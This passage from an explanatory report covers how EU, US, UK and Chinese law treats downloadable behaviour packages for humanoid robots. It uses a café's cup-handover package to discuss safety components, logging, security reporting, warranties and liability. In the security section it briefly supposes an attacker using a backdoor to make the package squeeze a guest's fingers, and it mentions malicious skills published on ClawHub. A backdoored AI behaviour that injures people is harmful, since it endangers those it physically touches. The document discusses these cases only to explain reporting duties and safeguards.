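Dealers face a stricter rule. An importer or distributor becomes the manufacturer if it modifies a robot so that compliance "might be affected", even if the robot needs no new protection. A dealer who preloads cup-handover therefore takes a greater legal risk than a café that installs it later.

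Private owners who modify a robot for their own use are exempt, which Euronorm calls strange because a guest is no safer in a private home than in a café. Robots sold only for household use may also fall outside the regulation, which excludes many household appliances that other EU laws cover. It is debatable whether a humanoid counts as a household appliance.

### Packages with a safety job

Cup-handover is probably not a regulated product under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, because its job is to hand over cups, not to perform a safety function. But a separately sold package that detects people and stops the arm is a safety component, which the regulation defines to include software. Its publisher needs a conformity assessment and a CE marking, and a store that distributes it has to check for the marking, the declaration of conformity and the instructions.

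An outside body must assess safety components that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and use machine learning. This clearly includes a person detector that keeps learning on the robot, but may not include one whose weights stay fixed after training. The preamble exempts software that can't learn or evolve and only executes programmed functions, which may cover fixed weights. But the reasons it gives for the strict rule, opacity and dependence on data, also apply to a fixed detector. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that manufacturers consider the meaning unsettled.

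Even if the rule doesn't apply, a person detector belongs to another listed category. Its publisher can assess it without an outside body only by following harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

The AI Act has its own definition of a safety component, which the European Union changed in the Digital Omnibus. It covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks and components whose failure endangers people. Cup-handover could fit the second part, but it would be high-risk on that basis only if the robot or the component also needed assessment by an outside body.

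For AI that does meet both conditions, the Commission must add requirements consistent with the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. These could cover training data, logging, human oversight and incident reporting. KAN, a German workplace-safety body, says in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the move was long contentious. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, expects the move's effectiveness to depend on what the Commission writes. In the meantime, robots must still meet the regulation's ordinary safety requirements.

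### Which records the law requires

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires new robots to:

- identify the software they need to operate safely, and make this information easy to obtain at all times;
- collect evidence of changes to their software or settings, whether legitimate or not;
- keep a log of interventions and of uploaded safety-software versions for five years after each upload;
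- keep data on safety-related decisions for one year, if their safety systems have self-evolving behaviour.

The robot must therefore record when cup-handover is installed and when the safety layer is updated. But the regulation doesn't clearly require it to record which package was moving its arm when someone was injured, or the forces and joint positions at that moment. The event log described earlier would record more than the law requires, and five years of it would take only about 555 MB per robot.

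The five-year and one-year records are kept "exclusively" to demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. They give the injured guest no right of access. A site that deletes video after 90 days also needs to check whether its robot has a learned safety filter, because the images might be part of the decision data it must keep for a year.

In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), groups representing machine-tool makers and other industries asked the Commission to postpone the cybersecurity requirements, including the five-year log, until 11 December 2027. They argued that the technical standards would arrive too late and that companies would have to redesign products twice. According to IBF Solutions, they put the cost at more than €1 million for each platform architecture. ETUC, the European trade union confederation,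 had opposed an earlier version of the request in November 2025, arguing that companies that had ignored the announced rules would not use the extra time either. None of the amendments that IBF Solutions lists up to 27 July 2026 grants the delay.

### Security flaws and updates

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices that companies sell in the EU. The publisher of a commercial cup-handover behaviour is probably a manufacturer under the act, as is the robot maker. From December 2027, both must provide security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. They must also prepare a bill of materials that lists at least the main software components, but it doesn't have to list the demonstrations used to train a policy.

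Manufacturers already have to report a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The example fleet performs 48,000 handovers in those first 24 hours, so reporting the vulnerability can't replace pausing the behaviour.

These duties depend on the cause of the danger. If an attacker uses a backdoor to make cup-handover squeeze someone's fingers, the publisher has to report it. If poor training causes the same injury, there may be no security vulnerability to report.

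### What a company's terms can exclude

Unitree's *Terms & Policies* contains warranty terms for robot owners but doesn't cover publishers' liability or the removal of packages from UniStore. Operators and publishers should ask Unitree for terms that cover both.

The warranty doesn't cover free repairs for many kinds of damage that a downloaded behaviour could cause, including damage from falls on level ground, collisions with people or objects in a complex environment, and incompatibility with third-party products. It also excludes damage from users' own programs in developer mode. A publisher testing cup-handover on its own robot would therefore probably have to pay for repairs if the arm hit its joint limits. An owner whose robot falls during a dance from UniStore might have to pay too, although EU consumers have a separate legal guarantee against faulty goods that a seller can't exclude.

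Safety instructions for Unitree humanoids on a Slovenian trade site (Legit, *Varnostna Navodila Unitree Humanoids*) exclude the manufacturer's liability for damage from improper use or unauthorised modifications. The site's instructions for a Unitree robot arm (Legit, *Varnostna navodila Z1*) limit compensation to the price of the product.

Such clauses can affect a dispute between Unitree and a business customer, but they can't defeat the guest's claim under the Product Liability Directive, which doesn't let companies limit or exclude their liability to an injured person by contract. The robot maker could still argue that it never consented to the modification. That argument is much stronger if the package came from an unknown website than if it came from the maker's own store.

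### The United States, the United Kingdom and China

In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can order a company to stop selling a hazardous consumer product and to repair it, replace it or refund the price. Manufacturers, distributors and retailers must report a potentially serious defect within 24 hours of having enough information to recognise it. The commission normally allows them up to ten working days to investigate first.

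These powers cover humanoids sold for home use but not those sold only to factories. It is uncertain whether a separately downloaded package is itself a consumer product. In practice, the commission could act against the robot and accept a software update as the repair.

In the United States, compensation depends mostly on state law, and courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. In May 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the Character.AI chatbot app proceed. A package that moves a robot arm should be an easier case because the harm is physical.

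Under the UK's voluntary code of practice for app stores, a store should verify that apps meet basic security and privacy requirements, provide a way to report malicious apps, and withdraw a clearly malicious app within 48 hours of confirming the problem. It should then review the developer's other apps. These measures would have helped with the ClawHub accounts that published hundreds of malicious skills, but the code does not deal with an honest publisher's clumsy handover. Withdrawing an app from the store also leaves installed copies running.

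The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, but doesn't clearly cover downloaded software. The Law Commission began a review of product liability in 2025. Northern Ireland is closer to the EU position because the Windsor Framework includes the Machinery Regulation, as the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) notes.

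China's Civil Code lets a person injured by a defective product claim compensation from either the producer or the seller. A producer or seller that discovers a defect after the sale must stop selling the product, warn customers or recall it, and is liable for additional harm if it acts too slowly. Separate rules from 2021 give makers of network products two days to report a security vulnerability to the authorities.

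China's rules specific to humanoids are less developed. In early 2026, a committee under the industry ministry published a framework for humanoid standards, with safety and ethics as one of its six parts. The framework organises the standards that China plans to write, including the 100 or more due by 2028, but it doesn't require a store to test a behaviour package.

### Legal duties and voluntary measures

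In the EU, the laws already require parts of what a careful store would do:

| Measure | Required by law | Still mostly voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Ten years of records of who supplied regulated machines and safety components; a software bill of materials from December 2027 | Records of demonstrations, consent and base models |
| Testing | The robot maker's risk assessment, including foreseen software | A movement test of each package by the store |
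| Logs | Evidence of software changes; five years of safety-software versions | The live package, motion data and protection by a hash chain |
| Removal | Manufacturers must correct, withdraw or recall unsafe machines and inform the authorities of the risk | Leases, remote disabling within hours and quick appeals |
| Incident reports | Exploited vulnerabilities and serious security incidents | Near misses with no security cause |

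Some of the voluntary measures may become compulsory in 2028 for AI that performs a safety function. The cup-handover package would probably still be outside those rules, even though it is the one that touches people.

An operator can close much of this gap by contract. Before installing cup-handover, the café could require the publisher to supply a provenance record and the platform to disable a dangerous version within an hour. It could also ask the robot maker to confirm in writing that its risk assessment covers the package. If all three refuse, the café is left with responsibilities it is poorly equipped to meet.
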